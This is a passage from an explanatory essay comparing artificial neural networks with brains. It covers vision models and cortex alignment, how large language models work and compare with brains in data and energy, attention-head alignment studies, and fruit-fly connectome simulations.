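No one has yet shown that these substitutes can replace backpropagation at scale. Leutenegger (2026), in *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings*, compared small networks with recordings from macaques. Networks trained by spike timing and predictive coding matched V1 and V2 best, with correlations of about 0.30 and 0.28. In IT, the small networks scored only 0.07 to 0.14, while a standard network trained on ImageNet with backpropagation reached 0.25. Leutenegger suspects that size and training data limited the small networks more than their learning rules did. The V1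 and V2 scores are also weak evidence for any learning rule, because untrained networks can score well in those areas.

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of backpropagation in brain recordings of people viewing photographs. If the brain sends errors back through its areas, the error signals should follow the first wave of activity and travel from later areas to earlier ones. For each picture, they calculated the error signals that backpropagation would produce in eight vision models, then tested whether these signals predicted brain activity. The signals did predict brain activity, including some that the models' ordinary activity did not explain, mainly in later visual areas.

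But the order was wrong. In DINOv3, the model the team studied most closely, the error signals from all layers matched the brain best at the same moment instead of one after another. Signals from the deepest layers matched the earliest brain areas, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms, even if they come to represent similar things. However, the team calculated the errors from the models' own training goals, and nobody knows what goal, if any, a brain pursues when a person passively looks at a photograph. The result therefore counts against these particular error signals more than against every process resembling backpropagation.

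### Vision transformers and the price of dropping local filters

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and his colleagues at Google showed that an image-recognition network could work without most of the layout borrowed from the cortex. Their vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, and treats them somewhat like the words of a sentence. In every layer, each square gathers information from all the others, in proportions that the network calculates from the squares' contents. Apart from the initial cutting, nothing in the design favours nearby squares over distant ones, so the network has to learn from examples that neighbouring parts of a picture tend to belong together. A convolutional network has this assumption built into its design.

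Learning this took a lot of data. Vision transformers that the Google team trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. The gap largely closed with 14 million pictures, and the transformers scored higher with about 300 million. The local filters therefore substitute for data, and their advantage fades as the data grows, much as Sutton would expect.

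Within months, researchers at Facebook had trained competitive vision transformers with less data, using ImageNet alone. They cropped, recoloured and mixed the pictures to get more out of each one. Their best results came from having the transformer also learn from the answers of a convolutional network, so it still benefited indirectly from the cortex's layout.

### Networks that resemble the cortex before training

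A trained network might resemble the cortex because of its layout or because of what it learned. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University separated these two explanations by studying untrained networks. Their paper, *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 13 November 2025, according to SciTechDaily.

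ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that researchers built dozens of convolutional, transformer and fully connected networks with random weights. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The researchers increased the number of units in the last layer by orders of magnitude, then fitted the usual formula to recordings from areas V4 and IT in macaques and to human brain scans.

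Extra units helped the convolutional networks far more than the other two kinds, which improved only a little. Some of the convolutional networks rivalled a fully trained AlexNet at predicting IT in monkeys. In people, the best came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70 per cent of its score in higher ones. The predictions got much worse when the researchers scrambled the pixels, so that each filter sampled scattered points instead of a connected patch. They also got worse when the researchers removed the function that sets a unit's negative outputs to zero.

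The convolutional layout clearly matters. The formula still learns from brain data, and a larger set of random features gives it more to choose from, but the transformers and fully connected networks did much worse with just as many features, so size alone does not explain the result. AlexNet is an old standard of comparison, though, and a network can match its score without accounting for everything the brain does.

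Untrained networks score lower in the higher visual areas under other methods of comparison. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, mainly used a method that involves no fitting and checks whether pairs of pictures that produce similar responses in the brain also do so in the network. In macaque V1, an untrained network matched the brain better than any trained one. In higher areas, earlier studies that they cite found untrained networks far behind. Even the V1 result depends on the details of the analysis. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), a small untrained network that labelled only 10 per cent of test images correctly matched human V1 better than a trained version that labelled 75 per cent correctly. But *Whether untrained networks beat trained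 ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) reports that this ranking changes with a convention for normalising the data.

Bonner argues that starting from the right blueprint could greatly speed up learning. His team's experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured resemblance to the brain, not speed of learning. When the team trained a simple classifier on the features of their best random network, it recognised scenes far less well than AlexNet. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* comes closer to testing the claim. It used an evolutionary search to find convolutional layouts that matched the brain with random weights, and some scored higher on alignment than trained classifiers. The layouts selected to match late visual areas also became competitive after ordinary training. The best evidence for Bonner's claim may still be the vision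 transformer, which shows how much extra data a network may need without local filters.

### Predicting the network from the brain

All these comparisons use the network to predict the brain. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, of York University in Toronto, also used the brain to predict the network, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 25 March 2026. They reasoned that if a network and a brain area represent pictures in the same way, each should predict the other about equally well.

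According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions. An earlier conference abstract by Muzellec and Kar (2025), *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, reports recordings from 288 sites in the IT of two macaques. The networks in that version included AlexNet, two newer convolutional designs and a vision transformer.

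Good models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, according to the abstract of the study's preprint, *Reverse Predictivity*. The neurons, in turn, predicted many of the models' units poorly or not at all. Two monkeys' brains, by contrast, predicted each other about equally well. The researchers concluded that the models contain features that IT lacks. The units that the neurons predicted well also best predicted how people and monkeys performed at recognising the objects.

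Two systems may work alike even when one predicts the other weakly. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of one network from different random starting points. The usual linear formulas predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, while a formula that accounted for the units' output function did much better. The comparison between monkeys partly answers this concern, because the same kind of mapping showed no asymmetry there. A few hundred recording sites also sample only a tiny part of IT, so a feature that they fail to predict might still exist in unrecorded neurons.

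The asymmetry also depends on how engineers train the network. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a term to the training goal that concentrated a network's activity in fewer dimensions. The share of the units' variation that IT neurons could explain rose from 12 to 29 per cent, and the harmonic mean of the two directions rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in forward prediction, from network to neurons, as modest, but these rounded figures suggest that it fell from near 60 per cent to about 33. The two directions therefore became more equal partly because the network predicted the brain less well. A network with fewer dimensions may also be easier to predict from a small sample of neurons.

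Even with these doubts, the reverse test makes it hard to argue that a network must recognise objects the way the brain does in order to do it well. Muzellec's talk abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, reports that two common ways to improve a model's performance, increasing its capacity and optimising it for a single task, made its units less predictable from the brain. Training on several behaviourally meaningful goals improved prediction both from brain to model and from model to brain, so a network can become more capable without becoming less like the brain.

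Mehta and Bonner found a similar gap between usefulness and likeness, but in networks that resembled human vision closely and had limited use. They trained networks to sort ImageNet's pictures into a few broad groups derived from the internal features of existing models. With as few as eight groups, the networks matched high-level visual cortex at least as well as networks trained on all 1,000 categories. They also matched people's judgements of which objects look alike more closely than any other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which had learned from far more data. However, a network that can only sort photographs into eight groups would be of little use for finer distinctions, such as telling a wolf from a husky.

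## Large language models and the brain

The vision transformer took its design from language processing. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the original transformer as a network for translating text, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. These models are general-purpose, and their design draws less on the brain than that of the language networks they replaced. This makes them hard to explain for anyone who thinks that broad intelligence requires copying the brain.

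### Attention in three words

A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The next step, attention, does not depend on how far apart two tokens are, so engineers also tag each token with its position.

The list for "bank" starts out the same whether the bank is beside a river or lends money. Attention adjusts it by mixing in information from the surrounding words. From each token, the model computes three further lists: a *query*, which describes what the token needs, a *key*, which describes what it offers, and a *value*, which is the information it passes on. If *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the calculation is

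$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns a row of scores into shares that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In the phrase "muddy river bank", the query for "bank" might be (1, 2, 0, 1). The model scores each key against this query by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For "river", the score is 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×1 + 1×1 = 6. The keys have four entries, so the model divides each score by √4, which is 2.

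| Token | Key | Score | Score divided by 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 9% |
| river | (1, 2, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| bank | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 24% |

Suppose that each value has two numbers, one for water and one for money: (1, 0) for "muddy", (4, 0) for "river" and (2, 2) for "bank". Weighting the values by these shares and adding them gives about 3.2 for water and 0.5 for money, so "bank" is now represented mainly in its riverside sense. In a real model, training sets the numbers, and they have no such clear labels. Without the division by 2, "river" would have received 87 per cent of the weight. Real keys are much longer and can produce much larger scores, which without the division would put nearly all the weight on one token and make the network hard to train.

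A unit that does this calculation with its own weights is called an *attention head*. Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 5,120 of them across 80 layers. In each layer, a small ordinary network also processes each token separately. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

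Researchers disagree about whether attention in language models came from the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the cortical principle of devoting limited resources to the inputs that matter. The Transmitter argues that the name is misleading, because human attention is selective and depends on expectations and will, whereas a transformer calculates how strongly every pair of words is related. The arithmetic would also be hard for neurons to do. Most steps in a neural network multiply activity by stored connection strengths, but attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which are activity that the model computes afresh for each text. Engineers therefore borrowed at most the general idea of selecting what matters, not the brain's way of doing it.

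The cortex is also wired differently from a transformer. Zador and colleagues note that the cortex's feedback connections are at least as numerous as its forward connections. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each new token. Each token it produces then becomes part of its next input, a loop through the text that The Transmitter describes as moving working memory outside the network. A transformer also lacks the continuing activity that a brain uses to track time, so ChatGPT cannot properly follow an instruction to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it calls on another program.

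### Learning to predict text

Engineers first train the model to predict the next token. Given "the flood burst the river's", an untrained model spreads its probabilities almost evenly over its vocabulary. After some training, it might give "banks" a probability of 20 per cent. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word, so if that word is "banks", the error is 1.61. If further training raises the probability to 80 per cent, the error falls to 0.22. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, whereas people had to label the photographs used to train AlexNet.

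This simple goal produces a broad system because the text covers many subjects. Predicting the next line of a proof requires different knowledge from predicting the next line of a recipe, and the model must use the same weights for both.

The training program adjusts those weights by backpropagation, which a brain may be unable to use because its connections probably learn mostly from local signals. But the difference users notice is when learning happens. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a longer report from the same workshop as the paper by Zador and colleagues, describes only two timescales in a language model: long, expensive training and fast use that leaves the weights unchanged. Animals learn over seconds, hours and years. When engineers keep training a finished model on new material, its earlier abilities tend to degrade.

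Brains seem to avoid this problem by dividing the work. According to a theory that Zador and colleagues describe, the hippocampus stores an episode after one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns slowly and extracts what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent episodes, and the cortex gradually absorbs them without losing what it already held. Language models can search documents and take in very long inputs, but these are only partial substitutes because neither changes the model's weights.

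### Learning from rewards

A model that only predicts text will continue a question with a plausible answer, a wrong answer or another question, because all of these occur in human writing. Engineers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In another, a program checks the model's answers to problems with definite solutions, such as those in mathematics or programming.

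Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a maths problem and the checker accepts two. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. In one common method, each right solution is scored as 0.75 above the average and each wrong one as 0.25 below it. The training program makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight solutions were right, the program would change nothing, because every reward would equal the average.

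This is the stage of training that most resembles something in the brain. Some neurons release the chemical dopamine in amounts that reflect how far a reward exceeds or falls short of what the animal expected, and this signal helps control which connections change. Zador and colleagues add that recent experiments show a more complicated process, in which dopamine signals differ between brain regions instead of carrying a single number. Other chemicals, such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine, also affect when and how much a region learns. An animal keeps learning from rewards all its life, whereas a model stops when its engineers release it.

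### Human text, without human tissue

Language models are first trained to reproduce what people write, so they directly imitate human output, but they do not copy the brain that produces it. Similarly, a synthesiser that learned from recordings of a violin could sound like one without having strings. Developers did not use brain measurements to build language models, and the models' layers do not correspond to any known brain circuit.

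Large language models are human-imitative in Michael Jordan's sense, and they are very well suited to Turing's typed imitation game. They are trained to predict text from every subject and period, which in Marr's terms is a problem that no brain evolved to solve. But solving it well means reproducing many of the results of human thought.

Reinforcement learning makes language models rely less on imitating human writing, because a checker accepts any correct proof, even if its steps would seem strange to a mathematician. But language models still start from human writing, whereas AlphaZero started from random play. They show that engineers can do without the brain's structure, but not that engineers can do without what brains have produced. This limits what they can tell us about the aeroplane argument, since engineers did not develop the aeroplane by training a machine on records of birds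 in flight.

### What one model can do

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 97.6 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also scored 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids shown before and after it is applied. The model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating ordinary computer software, and it transcribed printed string quartets far more accurately than its predecessor. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

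These are a company's claims about its own product, and one of its headline figures depends heavily on the set-up. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The gap suggests that a lasting working memory, which brains have and transformers lack, is valuable. But OpenAI supplied that memory with software, without copying how a brain remembers.

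Astra does much worse on mathematics that nobody has yet solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems, most of them unsolved for decades, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. This shows a real limit on its ability, though almost any human mathematician would do no better on the same test.

OpenAI's announcement credits research in next-token training, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model act as people intend. It does not describe the network's design, so some borrowing from neuroscience is possible. Artificial networks now solve problems that people need careful reasoning to solve, apparently without added biological detail. As recently as April 2025, the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that such detail would help a great deal, and that artificial networks had no way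 to reason like a human brain. They may still not reason like one.

This kind of breadth also matters to the dispute about an intelligence explosion, because people can give a general-purpose system the task of designing AI. However, Astra's breadth is mostly limited to tasks done on a computer. Zador and colleagues point out that no machine can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires constantly adjusting to slippery, breakable things.

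### Words and watts

Large language models learn from far more words than children do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

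Part of the difference comes from what each learner has besides words. A child has spent months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", as Zador and colleagues note, whereas a model encounters the word only among other words. Evolution also gave the child a brain with useful wiring, while the model starts with random weights. The model also learns more from its text than any child knows, including law, medicine and dozens of programming languages. Nobody can say how much of the ratio would remain after allowing for these differences, but a child certainly learns to speak from far less language than a transformer needs.

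A trained model can be more efficient when it faces something new. ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, counts a player's actions to measure how much experience it takes to work out a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that Astra was more efficient than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. A person also brings a lifetime of experience to a new game, so this may be the fairer comparison. It suggests that the inefficiency lies mainly in the initial training, and much less in what the model can do afterwards with a few examples.

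Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and that the brain runs on about 20 watts. That much electricity could power a brain for about 3,600 lifetimes of 80 years. But engineers can copy the finished weights, so one training run can serve millions of users, while each human brain has to learn for itself.

Using a model takes much less energy than training it. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, the amount a brain uses in 43 seconds. Few people could write a page on an unfamiliar subject in that time. A model that works on a programming task for hours uses far more energy, so how it compares with the brain depends on the task.

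Ramaswamy said that no neural network could ever run on 20 watts, presumably meaning one with a brain's abilities, since phones already run small networks on less. Leo Kozachkov, a neuroscientist quoted in the same Quanta article, questioned whether such comparisons make sense, because nobody has settled whether the brain's training includes hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

The brain still has clear physical advantages. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, and moving data between the two takes far more energy than the arithmetic itself. In a brain, the connections both store information and help process it. Only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment, whereas a typical transformer multiplies by billions of weights for every token. Chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 imitate this sparse activity by computing only when a signal arrives. They save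 a lot of energy on tasks with sparse activity, but widespread use would require algorithms designed for these chips.

### Comparing a model with a brain

A language model might have come to work like a brain even though nobody designed it to. Human brains produced the text it learned from, and the best way to predict that text might be to repeat the brain's calculations. Researchers look for signs of this by measuring brain alignment, as they do with vision models, but usually with brain recordings from people who are reading or listening. Many studies have found alignment between language models and the brain's language areas. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) scored individual attention heads and traced some of the alignment to them.

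Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, measured the alignment between language models and the brain on a pattern puzzle, and tested whether the models' brain-like parts matter to their performance. The human data came from an earlier experiment with 25 people, five of whom left before the last session. In each trial, a person saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the missing eighth, here B. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) while a camera tracked the person's gaze. The researchers took the 0.6 seconds of activity after the gaze landed on each icon and averaged the signals from 17 electrodes at the front of the head.

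The researchers then compared the brain with the models using pairs of patterns, as Mehta and Bonner had done with pictures. The experiment's eight patterns make 28 pairs. For each pair, they calculated a distance, the difference between the two brain responses. They gave 17 language models the same task with words or symbols in place of icons, and calculated the same 28 distances for each attention head. The better the two sets of distances agreed in rank order, the higher the head's brain score. With only three patterns, a head would match the brain perfectly if, in both, AAABAAA and ABBCABB were the closest pair and AAABAAA and ABCDEED were the furthest apart.

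The team also scored every head for its effect on the answer. They scrambled the start of the pattern in the question and in the solved examples before it, so the model could no longer work out the answer. Then they inserted one head's output from an intact prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. The heads that restored it most are called *function-vector* heads. They used a third score to identify *concept-vector* heads, whose output represents a pattern in the same way whether the question uses English words, German words or symbols.

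Heads with high brain scores did not tend to have larger effects on the answer, as they would have if brain-like heads were mainly responsible for it. The rank correlation between a head's brain score and its effect on the answer averaged 0.017 across the 17 models and never rose above 0.077.

### Removing the brain-like heads

Pinier and colleagues then disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and compared the damage with that from disabling the same number at random. The figures below are averages over the 17 models.

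| Heads removed first | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept-vector heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Heads most like human EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing when the researchers removed only 125 attention heads, chosen for their effect on the answer. Removing the most brain-like heads from that model did about as much harm as removing random ones. But in 15 of the 17 models, it did somewhat more harm than random removal, so the brain-like heads contribute something.

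One family of heads, which the researchers named novelty heads, gives most weight to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People also tended to look at that symbol, and the match with human gaze held in all 17 models. Oddly, removing novelty heads did less damage, on average, than removing heads at random. Llama-3.1-70B still scored 63.5 per cent after losing 800 of them, while losing 800 random heads typically took it below 50 per cent. In five of the eight patterns the lone symbol is also the answer, so nobody can tell whether people looked at it because it was unusual or because it was right. Either way, a head's attention can match human gaze without contributing much to the model's answer.

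The study used one kind of puzzle and one kind of EEG signal, and that signal partly reflects how people scan the icons and how hard they find the task. Brain scores are also noisy because there are only 28 distances to compare, and noise alone would weaken any correlation. Removing a head may do little harm if other heads can perform the same function. Pinier and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the likeness between models and brains measured with this signal.

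Other experiments found that alignment does matter. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained versions of BERT, an older language model, to predict brain scans poorly. One set of scans came from people reading a Harry Potter book. For six participants, alignment was significantly lower than in a version trained to preserve it, although the two versions modelled language about equally well. According to Pinier and colleagues, such misaligned models did worse on other language tasks.

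The two findings are compatible. Merlin and Toneva's training altered the whole model, and information about language that helps to predict brain activity may also be useful for many tasks. Pinier and colleagues found that, on their puzzles, looking for the brain-like parts of a model was a poor way to find its working parts. Brain alignment is therefore weak evidence that a language model reaches its answers the way a brain does.

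### The case for copying more

Researchers in NeuroAI, a field that draws on neuroscience to improve AI and on AI to study the brain, want engineers to look to the brain for ideas again. This view has a long history at the leading laboratories. In 2017 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in the journal *Neuron* that the brain could suggest new algorithms and help validate existing ones. They treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement. If the brain used a method that engineers had already tried, that would be a reason to keep working on it.

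Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. The brain proves that a three-pound organ running on 20 watts can produce general intelligence. But the agreed examples share many other features, such as being alive, and the argument gives no way to tell which ones are essential. The same reasoning could have led someone in 1800 to conclude that flight requires flapping.

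Zador and colleagues base their case on three things current systems do badly: acting in the physical world, learning continuously, and using data and energy efficiently. They call these gaps architectural and doubt that larger versions of today's models will close them. They recommend adopting several features of the brain, including memory systems that learn at different speeds and a structured starting point in place of random weights. Ramaswamy's team reported a small success of this kind in a 2024 preprint, which found that artificial neurons learned better when they fired at different rates.

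The gaps are real, but they don't show that engineers must copy the brain to close them. A better network design can be less like the brain, as the transformer was. According to The Transmitter, many researchers ten years ago expected progress in language to come from recurrent networks, which have internal loops as the brain does. Training those networks involves passing the error back through every earlier step in a sequence, and the error tends to shrink toward zero or grow out of control along the way. Transformers avoid that by making the whole sequence available at once. Digital computers can also perform operations that would be hard for neurons, so an engineer who kept to biology would give up useful tools.

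Workarounds may also be good enough for many purposes. OpenAI says that Astra can keep notes during a long programming job and search its earlier work when it runs out of room. Zador and colleagues would object that such methods simulate memory without learning. A person with severe amnesia can get through the day with a notebook but will struggle to master a new profession that way. It is still unclear whether better workarounds will be enough for machines, and the answer depends on which jobs people want them to do.

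To show that copying the brain is *necessary*, its supporters would need to identify an ability that no other design can achieve, whatever resources it uses. Physical skill is currently the best candidate, since animals have it and robots mostly don't. But even Zador and colleagues cite robots that walk over natural terrain and drones that race at champion level, both using learned controllers, and they expect that scaling up current methods may well bring further gains.

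The claim that copying the brain would save energy and training data has much better support, because the brain's low energy use and children's ability to learn language from relatively few words show that large savings are physically possible. It is less clear how much of the brain engineers would have to copy to achieve them. Simulating biological detail on ordinary chips takes computing power, and Ramaswamy himself says that researchers need to find the level of detail that justifies the computing power it requires. Copying might also speed up development, because a known solution narrows the search for a new one. Convolutional networks are the best precedent for this, but the recent history of language models suggests the opposite.

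Some engineers are now returning to networks with internal loops because transformers use so much energy. The new designs, such as Mamba, carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every pair of words, and in this respect they are more like a brain than transformers are. However, The Transmitter notes that they often lack the realism of neural circuits, and their designers have largely chosen operations that suit digital computers.

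## Copying a fruit fly's brain

Researchers in *brain emulation* map how the neurons in a particular brain connect, then try to run the same network as software. This is the most literal way to imitate a brain, because it copies the wiring cell by cell, even where nobody knows what it does. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has the largest nervous system that researchers have mapped completely. During 2026, simulations based on its wiring appeared to walk, groom, eat and play video games.

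### From tissue to wiring diagram

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers kill the animal, preserve its brain chemically, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick. They photograph the slices with electron microscopes, because electrons reveal detail at least ten thousand times finer than light does, as Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, explain. Software then lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. For FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, this proofreading took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

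The result is a very large table giving the number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another, between every pair of neurons. A simulation also needs each connection's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Researchers infer this from the microscope pictures, using software that predicts which chemical each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, the modellers treat the whole neuron as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory.

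### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. They used a *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, one of the simplest descriptions of a nerve cell. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires if the total gets high enough:

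$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{g-(v-V_{\text{rest}})}{T}\qquad\qquad\frac{dg}{dt}=-\frac{g}{\tau}$$

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52 millivolts (mV), and *g* is the input it has recently received. In the first equation, the voltage moves towards its resting level plus *g*, over a timescale *T* of 20 milliseconds. In the second, the input fades over a timescale *τ* of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. When a neuron's voltage reaches −45 mV, it fires, sending a signal to all its targets, and its voltage then returns to rest.

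Suppose a resting neuron receives signals from others that all fire at once:

| Neurons that fire | Jump in *g* | Effect on the voltage |
|---|---|---|
| One excitatory neuron with 100 synapses | 27.5 mV | Peaks at −47.7 mV after 9 milliseconds, so the neuron stays silent |
| Two such neurons | 55 mV | Reaches −45 mV after about 4 milliseconds, so the neuron fires |
| Two such neurons and an inhibitory one with 50 synapses | 41.25 mV | Peaks at −45.5 mV, so the neuron stays silent |

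Every neuron in the model follows the same equations with the same constants. Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the constants from earlier studies and tuned only the 0.275 mV value.

### What the fly model predicted

The team made the model's sugar-tasting neurons fire between 10 and 200 times a second and recorded which other neurons responded. They were most interested in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, activating the sugar-tasting neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's own wiring.

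The model also made a new prediction about a group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, that researchers had thought made low salt attractive to flies. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. The team then tested real flies, genetically altered so that red light would switch the neurons on. As the model had predicted, the light made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water but did not stop them from responding to strong sugar water.

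In a broader test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and compared the flies' movements with the model's predictions:

| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. This is probably the origin of the claim by Alex Wissner-Gross, co-founder of Eon Systems, that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no lift" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87 per cent. It is more informative that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did produce a lift, with only one false alarm.

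Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of their 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent if the proboscis screen is excluded. The predictions were about, for example, whether a certain neuron responds to water or is needed for feeding. This accuracy is remarkable for a model with one tuned number, but it does not measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a live one.

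### Eon's "uploaded" fly

Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, connected the model to a simulated body. On 8 March, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the fly had 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". That number matches the results of the 164 tests, but the researchers ran all of those before the model had a body.

Two days later the company explained how the fly worked in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system repeats four steps:

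1. Something happens in the virtual world. A leg touches sugar, for instance, or dust settles on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads the activity of a few *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions such as walking forward, turning or grooming.
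4. Separate controllers carry out the instructions by moving the legs and joints. This changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model selected an action but did not work out how to move six legs. In a live fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do that work, and the FlyWire map does not include them. Eon's engineers used only a small number of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. They called the activity in the model's visual system "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

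Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced with a few written rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Bingni Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues made a similar point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). They connected a fly's simulated body to a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons and no legs, and trained an artificial network to translate between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs until the body walked. So a simulated fly that walks convincingly is not evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it.

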